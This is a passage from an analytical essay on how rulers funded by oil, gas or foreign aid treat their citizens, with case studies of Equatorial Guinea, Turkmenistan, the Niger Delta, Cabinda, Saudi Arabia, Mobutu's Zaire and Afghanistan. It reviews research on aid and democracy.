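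The residents of Annobón, a small island about 500 kilometers from the mainland, fared much worse. In July 2024 they complained that a Moroccan construction company's dynamite was damaging their houses and farmland. The authorities detained 37 protesters and cut off the island's internet. The government justified the arrests by citing a 2022 declaration of independence on Annobón, according to UNPO, an organization that represents stateless peoples and minorities. A UN working group ruled in June 2025 that the detentions were arbitrary, and Obiang later pardoned all 37, according to News Central's *Equatorial Guinea Pardons 37 Detainees After Annobon Protest*.

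Annobón's internet was still off in September 2025, after 14 months, according to International IDEA's *Fourteen-month internet shutdown isolates Annobón island and halts basic services* (2025). Adetayo's *Entire island's internet shut down for a year after protesting construction* (2025) reports that by then banks had stopped operating and there was no emergency hospital care. The island is tiny and easy to isolate, so the government could punish it at little risk. On the mainland, the lawyer Anacleto Micha was still detained without outside contact in June 2026, according to the Observatory for the Protection of Human Rights Defenders' *Urgent Appeal to Implement the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention's Opinion* (2026). Security officers had arrested him in January 2024 after he accused senior officials of kidnapping and torture.

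### Niyazov's cuts in Turkmenistan

Turkmenistan has some of the world's largest gas reserves. Saparmurat Niyazov, its Soviet-era party chief, ruled it after independence in 1991 and encouraged a personality cult around himself as "Turkmenbashi", leader of the Turkmen. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Bertelsmann Transformation Index 2006* (2006), the government invested most of its profits outside the official budget, often badly, and health care and education suffered even as the economy grew.

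In 2004 Niyazov dismissed an estimated 15,000 health workers and replaced them with army conscripts. Midwives, hospital attendants and nurses were among the first to go, according to AZERTAC's *15 Thousand Medical Employees Fired in Turkmenistan*, and he justified the move as a way to save money. In early 2005 he announced that he would close all hospitals outside the capital, Ashgabat. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that he closed the regional hospitals, but according to the Open Society Foundations, outside experts could not establish how far he had carried out the plan because the government restricted travel and controlled the press.

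In January 2006 Niyazov canceled the pensions of about 100,000 people and reduced most of the others. The Global Nonviolent Action Database counts 400,000 pensioners in total, while the Taipei Times (2006) reported that 229,000 kept some pension, which implies a total of about 329,000. The newspaper also reported that pensions had ranged from $10 to $90 a month. Even if every canceled pension had been worth $90 a month, the cancellations would have saved only $108 million a year, at a time when gas exports earned well over a billion dollars. IWPR's *Turkmen Pension Shock* (2006) reported that some of the poorest pensioners lost everything.

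Niyazov blamed the pension cuts on mistakes in a census of farm workers, while others suspected that the government was short of money. Small protests broke out across the country. The government reversed the cuts the next year, and *2006: Senior Citizens Resist Pension Cuts in Turkmenistan* (2017) credits the protests. But Niyazov had died in December 2006, so the change of ruler is at least as good an explanation.

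His successor, Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedov, had been health minister when Niyazov dismissed the nurses. As president he spent tens of millions of dollars on modernizing health care. He also at first continued Turkmenistan's best-known benefit, the free allowances of gas, electricity and water that households had received since 1993. These probably cost the government little because it had few pipelines through which to export the gas instead. Berdimuhamedov reduced the allowances after energy prices fell and abolished them from the start of 2019, without large protests. His son Serdar became president in 2022.

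Health statistics from Turkmenistan are even less trustworthy than those from Equatorial Guinea, because officials conceal problems as well as failing to measure them. A low official death rate there is therefore almost no evidence of good health. For *The effects of dictatorship on health*, Rechel and McKee (2007) interviewed people with knowledge of the health system and found a policy of secrecy and denial. According to *COVID-19 denial in Turkmenistan veiling the real situation*, the government later denied having any cases of COVID-19, although it closed its borders and suspended passenger trains.

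### Forced cotton picking and limits on leaving

Every autumn, Turkmen officials make state employees pick cotton or pay someone else to do it. Those who refuse can lose their jobs or part of their pay, according to *Turkmenistan Cotton*, a report by the Cotton Campaign, a coalition against forced labor. Farmers who miss their quotas can be fined, lose their land or have their vegetable crops destroyed.

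Turkmenistan began working with the ILO in 2021 and took some steps to reduce forced labor in the 2023 and 2024 harvests. In 2025 it again sent large numbers of teachers, doctors and conscripts to the fields, according to the Cotton Campaign's *Leading the Fight Against State-Imposed Forced Labor in the Cotton Fields*. The child labor figure from ILO interviews with pickers rose from 11 percent in 2024 to 20 percent in 2025, as Just Style, a trade publication, reported in June 2026. The figure from staff of public institutions rose less, from 14 to 18 percent. People who fear punishment may understate the problem, so the level is less certain than the increase.

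The government also makes it hard to leave. Its consulates don't renew passports, so Turkmens abroad have to go home for new ones and may then face a travel ban, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Turkmenistan* (2026). Those banned include people suspected of dissent and their relatives, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Turkmenistan 2025*.

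A ruler who got nothing from his people and did not fear them would gain by letting them leave, because he would have fewer to feed and police. Turkmenistan's rulers evidently want something from their people, perhaps labor or perhaps silence, since emigrants can safely organize and talk to journalists. The travel bans on dissidents fit a desire for silence. The passport rule applies to everyone abroad, which suggests a broader wish for control, though it could also give officials more chances to demand bribes.

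### Comparing what the two rulers need

| Need | Equatorial Guinea | Turkmenistan |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Low but rising; oil and gas still bring in about four-fifths | Low; gas is the main source, and state employees bear some costs of the harvest |
| Labor | Low; foreigners run the oil fields and largely staff the best hospitals | Some; the state compels people to pick cotton |
| Armed and administrative service | High, from relatives and a loyal circle | High, from officials, police and conscripts |
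| Acquiescence | Some, mostly enforced by fear | High, enforced by fear, travel bans and, until 2019, free utilities |

Forced cotton picking in Turkmenistan shows that a ruler can need people's labor without having much reason to keep them healthy or educated. A doctor is no more useful in a cotton field than an unschooled teenager, and her patients go untreated while she works there. The state can get this labor by threatening her job, so it does not have to offer better wages or schools. Making her pay for a substitute works much like a tax, but gives her no more say over government spending.

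Obiang has less use for ordinary people's work, and he has needed a small number of loyal people far more than a healthy population. He has prepared more carefully for a coup than for any other danger. For years he relied partly on Moroccan soldiers as guards, and he began building an inland capital.

### Rents, rulers and weak opposition

Rents cannot explain Macías's rule, and Obiang's elite was misusing World Bank loans before the oil arrived. Oil greatly increased what that elite could take and let the government operate without much tax revenue or skilled local labor. The government could also now afford nurses, so a lack of money no longer excused a shortage of them. Nobody knows how Obiang would have treated people if there had been no oil, but his government's record in the 1980s gives little reason to think he would have treated them well.

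Personal rule helps to explain why policy changed so abruptly. Equatorial Guinea's schools reopened when Obiang replaced Macías, long before the oil boom. Turkmenistan's pensions and hospitals recovered under Berdimuhamedov, while the country still depended on gas. Berdimuhamedov had more money, because Russia had agreed in 2006 to pay about 50% more for the gas. Even so, lack of money had not forced Niyazov to replace midwives with soldiers. He could do it because no party or ruling family could stop him. But both successors were also personalist rulers, so personal rule does not always lead to policies as destructive as those of Macías and Niyazov.

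Earlier poverty and a weak state are a better explanation for Equatorial Guinea than for Turkmenistan. Macías left few doctors or teachers, and no government could have replaced them in five years. By 2011, after more than a decade of large oil revenue, this was a much weaker explanation. Turkmenistan inherited hospitals and near-universal schooling from the Soviet Union, and Niyazov dismantled much of this. Rechel and McKee found that other Central Asian countries had similar but milder health crises, so the Soviet collapse explains some of the damage but probably not all of it.

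Neither ruler faced a large organized movement trying to take national power, of the kind that helped bring schools and clinics to Oman. The lack of such a threat fits Eibl and Hertog's account, but it is hard to separate from repression. Macías killed or drove out many of the people who could have led an opposition, and Niyazov allowed none. Rents, personal rule and the lack of a threat probably reinforced one another, because a ruler with plenty of money and nobody to restrain him can destroy an opposition before it is strong enough to win concessions.

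## The Niger Delta and other regions that produce the resource

Equatorial Guinea's oil lies under the sea, but much of southern Nigeria's lies under farms, villages and fishing creeks. The Nigerian government needs this land but has much less need of the residents, because the industry employs few of them and the government collects little tax from them. A region where the state needs the land but not the people is a producing periphery. *The impact of oil industry-related social exclusion on community wellbeing and health* describes a long pattern, in Africa and elsewhere, of companies and governments extracting resources without involving or compensating residents.

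People in outlying regions that produce the resource may suffer neglect, harm or both. The government neglects them when it does not provide services such as clinics, schools and clean water. Pollution, displacement or force harms them by taking away something they already had. If an oil spill ruins a village's well, for example, the village is worse off than if nobody had found oil.

The argument from need can explain harm as well as neglect. Suppose a new pipeline would cost $100 million, save $30 million of oil and prevent $300 million of damage to farms and fishing. The country would gain from it, but a government funded by oil that cared only about revenue would lose $70 million by building it. If the government took a third of local incomes in tax, the pipeline would also protect $100 million of tax revenue, and the government would gain $30 million by building it. It would also gain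 by building the pipeline if a court made it pay for the damage.

### From the first oil to the destruction of Odi

Drillers found oil in the Niger Delta in 1956. When Nigeria became independent in 1960, its constitution gave each region half of the mining royalties and rents from its territory. Later governments, most of them military, cut the producing areas' share to 20 percent in 1975 and to as little as 1.5 percent in the 1980s. The 1999 constitution set a minimum of 13 percent. The fall from half to 13 percent is smaller than it looks, because the original half covered only royalties and rents, while the 13 percent applies to all federal revenue from natural resources.

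The cuts came as oil was replacing crops as Nigeria's main source of income. Between 1973 and 1981, agricultural exports fell from more than $1.5 billion to about $0.3 billion. The three largest ethnic groups had grown most of those crops and wanted to keep the proceeds in their own regions. They had less reason to defend regional shares once the money came mainly from the land of small ethnic groups in the Delta. The civil war of 1967 to 1970, in which the southeast tried to secede with much of the oil, also gave the central government a reason to take control of the revenue.

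In late October 1990, people in the village of Umuechem protested at a Shell facility, and the company asked for police protection. The police killed about 80 people and destroyed or damaged 495 houses. An official inquiry later blamed the police.

The Ogoni, who live in a small area east of Port Harcourt, organized the best-known protest movement. The writer Ken Saro-Wiwa led the Movement for the Survival of the Ogoni People (MOSOP), which sent the government a bill of rights in 1990. In 1993 he joined about 300,000 people in a march for a share of oil revenue and more political autonomy. Violence followed, and oil production in Ogoniland stopped that year.

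In May 1994 a mob killed four Ogoni chiefs who opposed Saro-Wiwa. The military government accused him and other activists of inciting the murders, although two prosecution witnesses later said they had accepted bribes to testify. A special tribunal convicted nine men, and the government hanged them on November 10, 1995.

Nigeria returned to civilian rule in May 1999. That November, after a gang killed 12 police officers in Bayelsa State, President Olusegun Obasanjo's government sent soldiers to the town of Odi. The soldiers destroyed nearly every building. The government first reported 43 deaths, while an environmental group estimated nearly 2,500.

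### How sabotage became leverage

The Ogoni had stopped production in their own area, but that area supplied only a small part of Nigeria's oil. Armed groups could threaten much more of the country's oil because pipelines run for hundreds of miles through creeks and swamps that the army cannot fully watch. One of the largest, the Nembe Creek Trunk Line, could carry up to 150,000 barrels a day, according to Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη BBC*. At $80 a barrel, a few men who shut it down would block $12 million of oil a day. The government needed these men to leave the pipelines alone, even though it did not need their taxes or labor.

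The Movement for the Emancipation of the Niger Delta, a loose alliance of armed groups, began a campaign of attacks and kidnappings in early 2006 that soon cut Nigeria's oil production by about a quarter. In 2009 President Umaru Yar'Adua offered the fighters an amnesty. Those who gave up their weapons received training and 65,000 naira (about $430) a month, more than three times the minimum wage set in 2011. About 15,000 people signed up at first, and enrollment later reached about 30,000. Attacks declined and production recovered.

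The stipends cost far less than the oil at risk was worth. Paying 30,000 people at that rate cost about $155 million a year. If the amnesty restored 500,000 barrels a day, it restored $14.6 billion a year in sales at $80 a barrel. Training and other payments added to the cost, but the government still had a strong financial reason to pay.

Events in 2016 support the view that these payments bought peace. President Muhammadu Buhari's government reduced the program's budget and tried to arrest a former commander on corruption charges. A new group, the Niger Delta Avengers, then attacked pipelines, and production fell to its lowest level in more than two decades. The government later restored much of the funding. However, the attempted arrest may have provoked the attacks as much as the budget cut did.

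The stipends went to people who had fought, or claimed to have fought, and not to villagers who had lost their fishing. Several former commanders also received contracts to guard the pipelines. The region as a whole gained a development commission in 2000 and a federal ministry in 2008. Goodluck Jonathan, who comes from the Delta, became vice president in 2007 and president in 2010. These concessions mostly concerned the Delta, which fits the cross-country finding that separatist threats generally don't lead rulers to expand welfare nationwide.

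The 13 percent share has also done less for villagers than it might have, because it goes to state governments. James Ibori, who governed Delta State from 1999 to 2007, pleaded guilty in London in 2012 to fraud and money laundering. Like the Brazilian mayors who received oil royalties, state governors spend money they don't have to raise from local taxpayers.

Sabotage also harms the people who live near the pipelines. *Effects of oil spills on fish production in the Niger Delta* links much of the vandalism to young people's anger over government neglect and corruption, but notes that the vandalism adds to the spills that ruin land and water. Sabotage also makes compensation harder to get, because Nigerian law generally excuses a company from paying for spills that saboteurs cause.

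### Contaminated water and newborn deaths

Nobody knows how much oil has spilled in the Delta, but *Health Risks Associated with Oil Pollution in the Niger Delta, Nigeria* cites an estimate of 9 to 13 million barrels over 50 years. The most detailed survey of one area is the *Environmental Assessment of Ogoniland* (2011), which the United Nations Environment Programme carried out at the Nigerian government's request. Its team analyzed more than 4,000 samples and investigated the soil and groundwater at 69 sites in detail.

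UNEP found oil in water from 28 wells in 10 communities. Seven of the wells had at least 1,000 times the level that Nigeria allows in drinking water, and people told the team they had no other supply. In one community, Nisisioken Ogale, well water contained benzene, which causes cancer, at more than 900 times the World Health Organization's guideline. A layer of refined oil 8 centimeters thick floated on the groundwater there, near a pipeline owned by Nigeria's state oil company.

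Shell's records listed 15 of the sites UNEP investigated as fully cleaned up, but pollution at 10 of them still exceeded both the company's and the government's limits. Government inspectors were poorly placed to object because they depended on oil companies for transport to some spills. The state oil company was also a partner in the venture Shell ran, so stricter rules would have cost the government money.

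UNEP also found that local fish were safe to eat, although pollution had ruined many fishing grounds, and that benzene in the air was often at levels common elsewhere. Illegal refineries had also caused some of the damage. Oil companies paid for the study, but this probably did not soften its findings much, since it criticized Shell. The larger limitation is that UNEP mostly measured what people were exposed to, not how many became ill or died as a result.

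Bruederle and Hodler (2019), in *Effect of oil spills on infant mortality in Nigeria*, tried to estimate how many infant deaths the spills caused. They combined official records of 5,296 spills with a 2013 survey in which mothers reported their children's births and deaths. Among mothers living within 10 kilometers of a recorded spill, they compared children conceived before the first nearby spill with siblings conceived after it. Comparing siblings rules out lasting differences between mothers, such as where they grew up, as an explanation for the results. They also adjusted for local trends and for details such as birth order and the mother's age.

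After a nearby spill, deaths in the first month of life rose by 38 per thousand births, about equal to the sample's average rate of 37. The estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval roughly 9 to 68), and the rise in deaths over the whole first year was not statistically significant. The sample averaged fewer than two births per mother, so many children had no sibling to be compared with.

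More puzzlingly, spills during pregnancy had no detectable effect on deaths in the first month. If oil harms a developing fetus, those spills should increase these deaths too, though fewer births fall into that group. But the records miss many spills, so some children counted as unexposed had probably been exposed, which would make the estimate too low.

Bruederle and Hodler calculate that oil spills before conception killed about 16,000 newborns in Nigeria in 2012. This assumes that their uncertain estimate of the effect is correct, but even an effect at the bottom of the range would imply nearly 4,000 deaths. The 16,000 deaths are for the whole country, including places far from the wells where pipelines carry oil. The estimated effect was smaller in the Delta states (33 per thousand) than outside them (53 per thousand), perhaps because the Delta was already so polluted.

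Oil companies also burn off the gas that comes up with the oil, and about two million Nigerians live within four kilometers of a flare. In *The Fire That Does Not Go Out*, Alimi and Gibson (2026) found more respiratory illness and fever among young children with greater exposure to flaring, but no robust link to deaths. They do not claim that flaring caused the illness. They also show how little the government once charged companies for flaring. Before it raised the penalty about eightyfold in 2018, companies would have paid about $8 million a year if they had paid every fine in full, while the gas they burned in 2018 was worth an estimated $761 million.

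### Lawsuits, Shell's sale and the cleanup

Some Delta communities have sought compensation in England, where Shell has its headquarters. A pipeline began leaking into Bodo Creek in August 2008. According to *Conflicts*, a study of oil exploration and water, Shell says it learned of the leak only in October and then took more than a month to repair it. A second leak in December lasted more than two months. Equipment failure caused both leaks, and more than 13,000 people lost their fishing. Shell agreed in 2015 to pay the community £55 million after residents sued in London.

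A larger case, brought by the Bille and Ogale communities, is due for trial in London in May 2027. Britain's Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed in 2021, rejecting Shell's argument that it should be heard in Nigeria. The Bille claim covers more than 100 leaks between 2011 and 2013, according to allAfrica's *Shell Faces Trial Over Alleged Misleading Evidence in Nigeria Oil Spill Case*. Residents want $250 million in compensation and $750 million for cleanup. Shell blames most of the damage on "endemic oil theft" by criminal gangs, according to Law360's *Shell Blames Nigerian Oil Spills On Criminal Theft Gangs*.

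The residents also allege that Shell's witnesses misled the courts about how much control the parent company had over its Nigerian subsidiary. After hearings in July 2026, the High Court refused to postpone that question until after the main trial, according to Solicitors Journal's *High Court allows Shell trial claims*. Világgazdaság's *Kapitány István korábbi kenyéradóját sötét múlt terheli* (2026) quotes a 2008 internal email in which a senior Shell executive worried that cleanup crews were putting contaminated material in unlined pits, and that the land might look restored while the deeper soil remained polluted. Shell denies misleading the courts and says its subsidiary spent hundreds of millions of dollars on cleanup that Nigerian regulators certified.

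Nigeria's Federal High Court was less receptive to one of the largest claims and dismissed it, Simon (2026) reports in *Pollution*. The king of Ekpetiama, in Bayelsa State, had sued Shell for $12 billion and challenged its March 2025 sale of its onshore business to Renaissance, a mostly Nigerian consortium. He argued that the government had approved the sale before Shell met its environmental obligations, according to CNews' *Nigéria : un roi réclame 12 milliards de dollars à Shell* (2025). Campaigners want him to appeal. Renaissance has no parent company in London, so residents may find it harder to sue there over future spills.

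On June 12, 2025, President Bola Tinubu pardoned the nine Ogoni men hanged in 1995 and gave them national honors. Many campaigners wanted the government to exonerate them instead, because a pardon implies guilt. Tinubu's government was also negotiating with Ogoni leaders about restarting oil production, so it had a practical reason to seek their goodwill.

The Ogoniland cleanup began in June 2016, almost five years after UNEP called for emergency action on drinking water. *HYPREP Plans Donor, Diplomatic Conference, Remediates 30 of 65 Ogoni Sites* (Addeh, 2026) reports that the cleanup agency, HYPREP, had closed 30 of 65 contaminated sites by May 2026. Thirteen of the 30 had recovered naturally. Crews were working on another 17. The 18 most dangerous sites, all in residential areas, were still being surveyed, although UNEP had recommended giving priority to places where people were known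 to be at risk.

HYPREP also reports that oil in the groundwater at four sites has fallen below 600 micrograms per liter, which it describes as a World Health Organization benchmark. But UNEP gives this figure as Nigeria's standard for groundwater. The Nigerian limit for drinking water is 3 micrograms per liter, so a well could meet the groundwater standard with nearly 200 times as much oil as is allowed in drinking water.

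The cleanup has brought benefits. HYPREP has connected 49 communities to piped water, according to *How HYPREP’s Intervention is Transforming Ogoniland a Decade After* (Ibunge, 2026). *Ogoni Cleanup* (Ibunge, 2026) reports that MOSOP leaders praised HYPREP's projects after touring them in November 2026, though HYPREP gave them the tour. *HYPREP* (Ibunge, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the state government had still not provided staff for a finished 43-bed hospital. The environment minister has warned that the money has nearly run out (Addeh, 2026, *HYPREP Rallies Support for Ogoni Cleanup as FG Recommits to N’Delta Restoration*).

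### The Delta under elected governments

Treatment like the Delta's evidently does not require autocracy. Nigeria has had elected governments since 1999, but soldiers destroyed Odi less than six months after the return to civilian rule, and most of the spills that Bruederle and Hodler studied happened under elected presidents.

Elections give the Delta's smaller groups little protection because politicians can win without their votes. Ogoniland had about 832,000 of Nigeria's 140 million people in 2006, or 0.6 percent. Voters elsewhere share the oil revenue but suffer little of the harm from oil production. Nigerian elections have also been badly flawed, above all in 2007, so the Delta does not show how residents would fare under a well-run democracy.

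Civilian rule has still given people in the Delta more ways to fight back. Jonathan became president through electoral politics. In 2013 a federal court ordered the government to pay 37.6 billion naira for the destruction of Odi, and the government eventually settled for 15 billion.

Child deaths suggest that neglect in Nigeria is not mainly a problem of the oil regions. A 2018 national survey found that, over the previous ten years, about 73 of every thousand children died before age five in the zone that includes most of the Delta, compared with about 187 in the northwest, which produces hardly any oil. The Delta average includes large cities and may hide much worse conditions in the creeks. Still, Delta residents have a stronger case that oil has harmed them than that the government has denied them services it gives other Nigerians.

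### Cabinda and Saudi Arabia's Eastern Province

Cabinda, a small province cut off from the rest of Angola by a strip of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, once supplied more than half of the country's oil. Its people considered themselves separate before oil production began. Local leaders signed their own treaty with Portugal in 1885, and separatists founded their main movement in 1963, five years before production started. Oil did make the Angolan government more determined to keep Cabinda.

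Residents of Angola's Cabinda province have less leverage than Delta residents, partly because they can't easily reach the oil. Most of it lies offshore, and the foreign oil workers live in a guarded compound. Separatists have killed soldiers and kidnapped foreigners, but they have never cut production as the Delta's militants did. The government has relied heavily on troops, though it also signed a peace agreement with one faction in 2006 and returns a small share of oil revenue to the province.

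Nearly all of Saudi Arabia's oil comes from the Eastern Province, where most of the country's Shiite minority lives. Shiite citizens receive free schooling and health care, but the government largely excludes them from senior posts in the army and police. Security forces killed Shiite protesters in 1979 and again after 2011. In 2017 the authorities demolished the old quarter of Awamiyah, a Shiite town, during fighting with local gunmen, and thousands of people had to leave.

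Religion explains this treatment better than oil does. Religious forces hostile to Shiites helped the Saudi ruling family conquer the area in 1913, 25 years before the discovery of oil. Sunni citizens in the same province have generally prospered. The Ismailis of Najran, another Shiite group, have complained of similar discrimination although they live far from the oil fields. Oil may still make the government more afraid of Shiite unrest, because a rebellion in the Eastern Province would threaten most of its income.

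Ethnicity is harder to separate from oil in Nigeria, because the people who live above the oil mostly belong to small ethnic groups. Ethnic politics probably explains much of how governments have divided the revenue. It explains the pollution less well, since Bruederle and Hodler found that spills were at least as deadly outside the Delta, where pipelines run through the land of other groups.

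## Rulers funded by foreign patrons

Most of the governments described so far have relied on oil or gas revenue. Other rulers depend on a patron, a foreign government whose money, arms or troops keep them in office. *The curse of aid* (Djankov, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2005) reports that aid covered two-thirds of Burkina Faso's government budget between 1985 and 1989. Companies that buy oil rarely ask a ruler to change how he governs, but a patron can demand changes and stop paying if he refuses.

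### Money a ruler can spend freely

| Kind of support | Example | How freely the ruler can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Development aid | A donor builds and staffs rural clinics | Hardly at all, unless he would have paid for the clinics himself |
| Budget support | Under a 2022 agreement, the United States planned to pay Jordan's treasury about $845 million a year | Almost freely once the money arrives |
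| Military aid | The United States gives Egypt about $1.3 billion a year, mostly to buy American equipment | Only on the armed forces, though it frees money he would have spent on arms |
| Base rent | In 2014 the United States agreed to pay Djibouti $63 million a year for a military base | Almost freely |
| Protection by foreign troops | French paratroopers restored Gabon's president to office after a coup in 1964 | He cannot spend it, but he needs less loyalty from his own soldiers |

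Economists call aid fungible if it goes straight to the treasury or pays for something the government would have bought anyway. If a donor spends $50 million on rural schools, a ruler who had planned to build them can spend his own $50 million on guards instead, while one who would never have built them has no more to spend than before. A neglectful ruler may therefore gain less from a school project than a conscientious one. *Aid is Not Oil* (Bermeo 2016) cites a similar argument by the economist Paul Collier about governments that are unable or unwilling to undertake development projects.

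A ruler can gain more from aid if officials steal the money. Djankov and colleagues cite a Ugandan survey that found primary schools received, on average, only 13 percent of the grants meant for them between 1991 and 1995. Donors sometimes keep money away from officials to prevent such theft. Britain, for example, paid for some education in Kenya through a separate bank account.

### The claim that aid works like oil

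Three studies are the main evidence that aid harms politics as oil does. In one of them, *The Curse of Aid* (2008), Djankov and colleagues studied 108 recipient countries from 1960 to 1999 in five-year periods. In an earlier version of the paper, a country's democracy score fell by 0.6 to 1 point on a 10-point scale if its aid over five years exceeded that of three-quarters of the sample. The same level of oil revenue lowered the score by only 0.02 points, so they concluded that aid was the bigger curse. The published version estimates the effect of aid at 0.5 to almost one point.

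Donors may send more aid to countries whose politics are already getting worse, which would make aid look harmful. Djankov and colleagues therefore replaced each country's actual aid with the amount predicted by its income, its population and its membership of groups that donors favored, such as Central America and the Franc Zone of mostly former French colonies in Africa. This method works only if poverty or a French colonial past affects democracy through aid alone, which is hard to believe.

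The long-run estimate is also implausibly large. It implies that aid averaging just 1.9 percent of GDP over four decades would eliminate all the democracy a typical recipient started with. But Mali, where donors at times paid more than a third of the budget, held competitive elections from 1992 and remained a democracy for two decades.

In *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*, Morrison (2009) argued that any money a government can spend without taxing its people helps both democracies and dictatorships last. He counted a regime change when a country's score on a 21-point democracy scale moved at least three points in either direction. In 98 countries between 1973 and 2001, foreign grants, income from state companies and other nontax revenue such as loans all made such changes less likely.

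Ahmed (2012), in *The Perils of Unearned Foreign Income*, compared 97 countries between 1975 and 2004 and found that aid and migrants' remittances made governments in more autocratic countries less likely to lose office. To separate cause from effect, he also used changes in the oil price. Aid and remittances to poor Muslim autocracies without oil rise with that price, and a high price lets Gulf governments give more, whatever is happening in the recipient's politics.

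Morrison and Ahmed agree that this money keeps autocrats in power, but disagree about what it does for everyone else. Morrison expects a dictator to spend it on poorer citizens, who might otherwise rebel. Ahmed reports that it let autocrats cut their own welfare spending and pay for patronage instead. Morrison's view is close to the prediction that rulers with oil buy off their citizens, and Ahmed's to the prediction that they neglect them. So even if aid does prolong autocracies, that doesn't show how their people fare.

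### The end of the Cold War

The effect of aid can change with the patron's priorities. Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, reanalyzed an earlier study of sub-Saharan Africa from 1975 to 1997 and found that aid had a small positive effect on democracy, but only after the Cold War. He argues that Western governments could not credibly threaten to cut off an African ally while they needed his support against the Soviet Union, but could after the Soviet collapse.

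Bermeo adds that donors can choose aid that is harder to misuse. In her model, a democratic donor wants a favor from a dictator, such as a vote at the United Nations. Suppose he will grant it for $200 million in cash or for $300 million in clinics and schools, since he prefers money he can control. Cash saves the donor $100 million but helps the dictator resist democracy, so the donor pays cash if it values the harm to democracy at less than $100 million. If the donor comes to care enough about democracy, it will switch to clinics and schools, and total aid may rise while the amount the dictator can spend freely falls.

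Bermeo tested this on 129 developing countries between 1973 and 2010, using aid from democratic donors and counting improvements of at least three points on the scale Morrison used. Up to 1990, twice as much aid per person was associated with roughly 15 percent lower odds of such an improvement in a given year. From 1993 on, more aid was associated with slightly higher odds, though the difference was not statistically significant. Twice as much oil revenue per person, however, was still associated with about 9 percent lower odds in the later period.

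Bermeo found that aid still seemed to obstruct democracy after the Cold War in one group of countries, the five largest recipients of American military aid in each year. That group provides at most 90 observations over 18 years, and democracy improved in only about 4 percent of all observations, so this result probably depends on a few events. She also infers the kind of aid these countries received from its apparent effects rather than measuring it directly. Still, it makes sense that donors would be lenient with the allies they most need.

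Bermeo also re-examined earlier studies. Using Morrison's data, she found that foreign grants were associated with stability before 1989 but not after 1991, while income from state companies showed the opposite pattern. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith had treated aid and oil as equivalent in their work on leaders' survival, but their separate estimate for aid was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In Ahmed's data, a faulty conversion of the democracy scores made one step at the autocratic end count more than 200 times as much as one at the democratic end. After Bermeo corrected this and other problems, aid no longer made autocratic governments significantly less likely to fall.

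Her corrections do not refute Ahmed's evidence from oil prices, which is a separate test. But that evidence mostly concerns money from Gulf governments, and Brookings' *Aid is not oil* reports Bermeo's view that aid from authoritarian donors differs from aid from democratic ones. In earlier research, she found that after the Cold War, aid from oil-rich autocracies entrenched dictatorships while aid from democracies did not. Both may be right, Ahmed about Gulf money and Bermeo about aid from democracies.

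### Conditions, monitoring and withdrawal

Aid can help citizens if the patron attaches conditions and enforces them. Marinov and Carnegie (2017), in *Foreign Aid, Human Rights and Democracy Promotion*, tested this using the rotating presidency of the European Union's Council. A country receives considerably more aid when its former colonizer holds the presidency during budget-making. Because the rotation is unrelated to how the recipient treats its people, the comparison is better evidence of cause than most in this field. The extra aid improved human rights. This is weak evidence about patrons that attach no conditions or want only a military base.

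A patron can also watch how a ruler spends the aid. *Did aid promote democracy* (2015) argues that donors supervise technical assistance, such as expert advisers and training, more closely than other aid. African rulers who received their aid in this form had less to spend on supporters, and some had to concede political rights to opponents.

Altincekic and Bearce (2014), in *Why there Should be No Political Foreign Aid Curse*, argue that aid is less constant than oil revenue, so it is a poor way to fund either repression or benefits that keep people quiet. They found no association between aid and any of their measures of these two strategies. But the measures are crude and could miss a real effect, especially in the few countries where a patron pays for most of the army.

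Sudden withdrawal of aid is dangerous for citizens as well as rulers. Richard Nielsen and colleagues found in 2011 that sharp falls in aid made armed conflict more likely. Gulf governments began giving very large amounts of aid in 1973, but oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s. From the late 1980s to 2000, eight mostly Muslim countries had civil wars that killed at least 1,000 people a year in battle, according to Simon Fraser University's Beedie School of Business. Most of the conflict was in countries without oil, and research by Ahmed and Eric Werker suggests that foreign aid was one factor.

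### Mobutu's Zaire

Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) from 1965 to 1997, shows how little a patron may ask on behalf of the population. Zaire received hundreds of millions of dollars in aid a year for supporting the fight against communists in neighboring Angola. In the 1980s the United States also sent weapons to Angolan rebels through Zaire.

Mobutu's patrons supplied soldiers as well as money. When exiled rebels invaded the mining province of Shaba in 1977, French aircraft flew in Moroccan troops. The rebels invaded again in 1978 and took the town of Kolwezi, and French and Belgian paratroopers drove them out. Mobutu's own army performed badly both times, but he could survive with an army too weak to threaten him because foreign troops would fight for him.

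Mobutu's foreign patrons knew about the corruption in Zaire. In 1978 the IMF sent Erwin Blumenthal, a German central banker, to help run the country's central bank. He warned in a 1982 report that corruption left creditors no prospect of getting their money back, but foreign governments and the IMF continued to lend. According to World Bank figures cited by the political scientist William Reno, social services fell from 17.5 percent of government spending in 1972 to about 2 percent in 1990.

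The United States and Belgium withdrew most of their support for Mobutu in 1990 and 1991, once the Cold War was over. In September 1991 unpaid soldiers looted Zaire's capital. French and Belgian troops came, this time to evacuate foreigners. Copper output collapsed from more than 400,000 tons a year in the late 1980s to less than 50,000 by 1993, so Mobutu lost much of his mineral income at about the same time as his aid.

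Mobutu nevertheless stayed in office until May 1997, when rebels backed by Rwanda and Uganda took the capital. He had agreed in 1990 to allow other parties, but then divided and bribed the opposition. His government printed money until inflation reached thousands of percent a year, and soldiers and officials lived by extorting payments from the public. Losing his patrons weakened him but did not give him a reason to rebuild clinics and schools. By then he had no working state to rebuild them with, and perhaps did not expect to rule long enough to benefit.

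### The Afghan republic

In Afghanistan, foreign governments paid for most of the state's spending and provided much of its defense. The World Bank estimated in 2019 that public spending was about $11 billion a year. Donors paid $8.5 billion of that, or 77 percent, and the government raised the other $2.5 billion itself.

Congress provided about $148 billion for reconstruction in Afghanistan between 2002 and 2021, according to the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the American government's auditor. Roughly 60 percent went to the Afghan army and police. SIGAR identified at least $26 billion lost to waste, fraud and abuse. When American officials began counting soldiers and police with biometric records in 2019, the reported total fell by about 42,000. Some of the missing men had existed only on the payroll, so that commanders could collect their wages.

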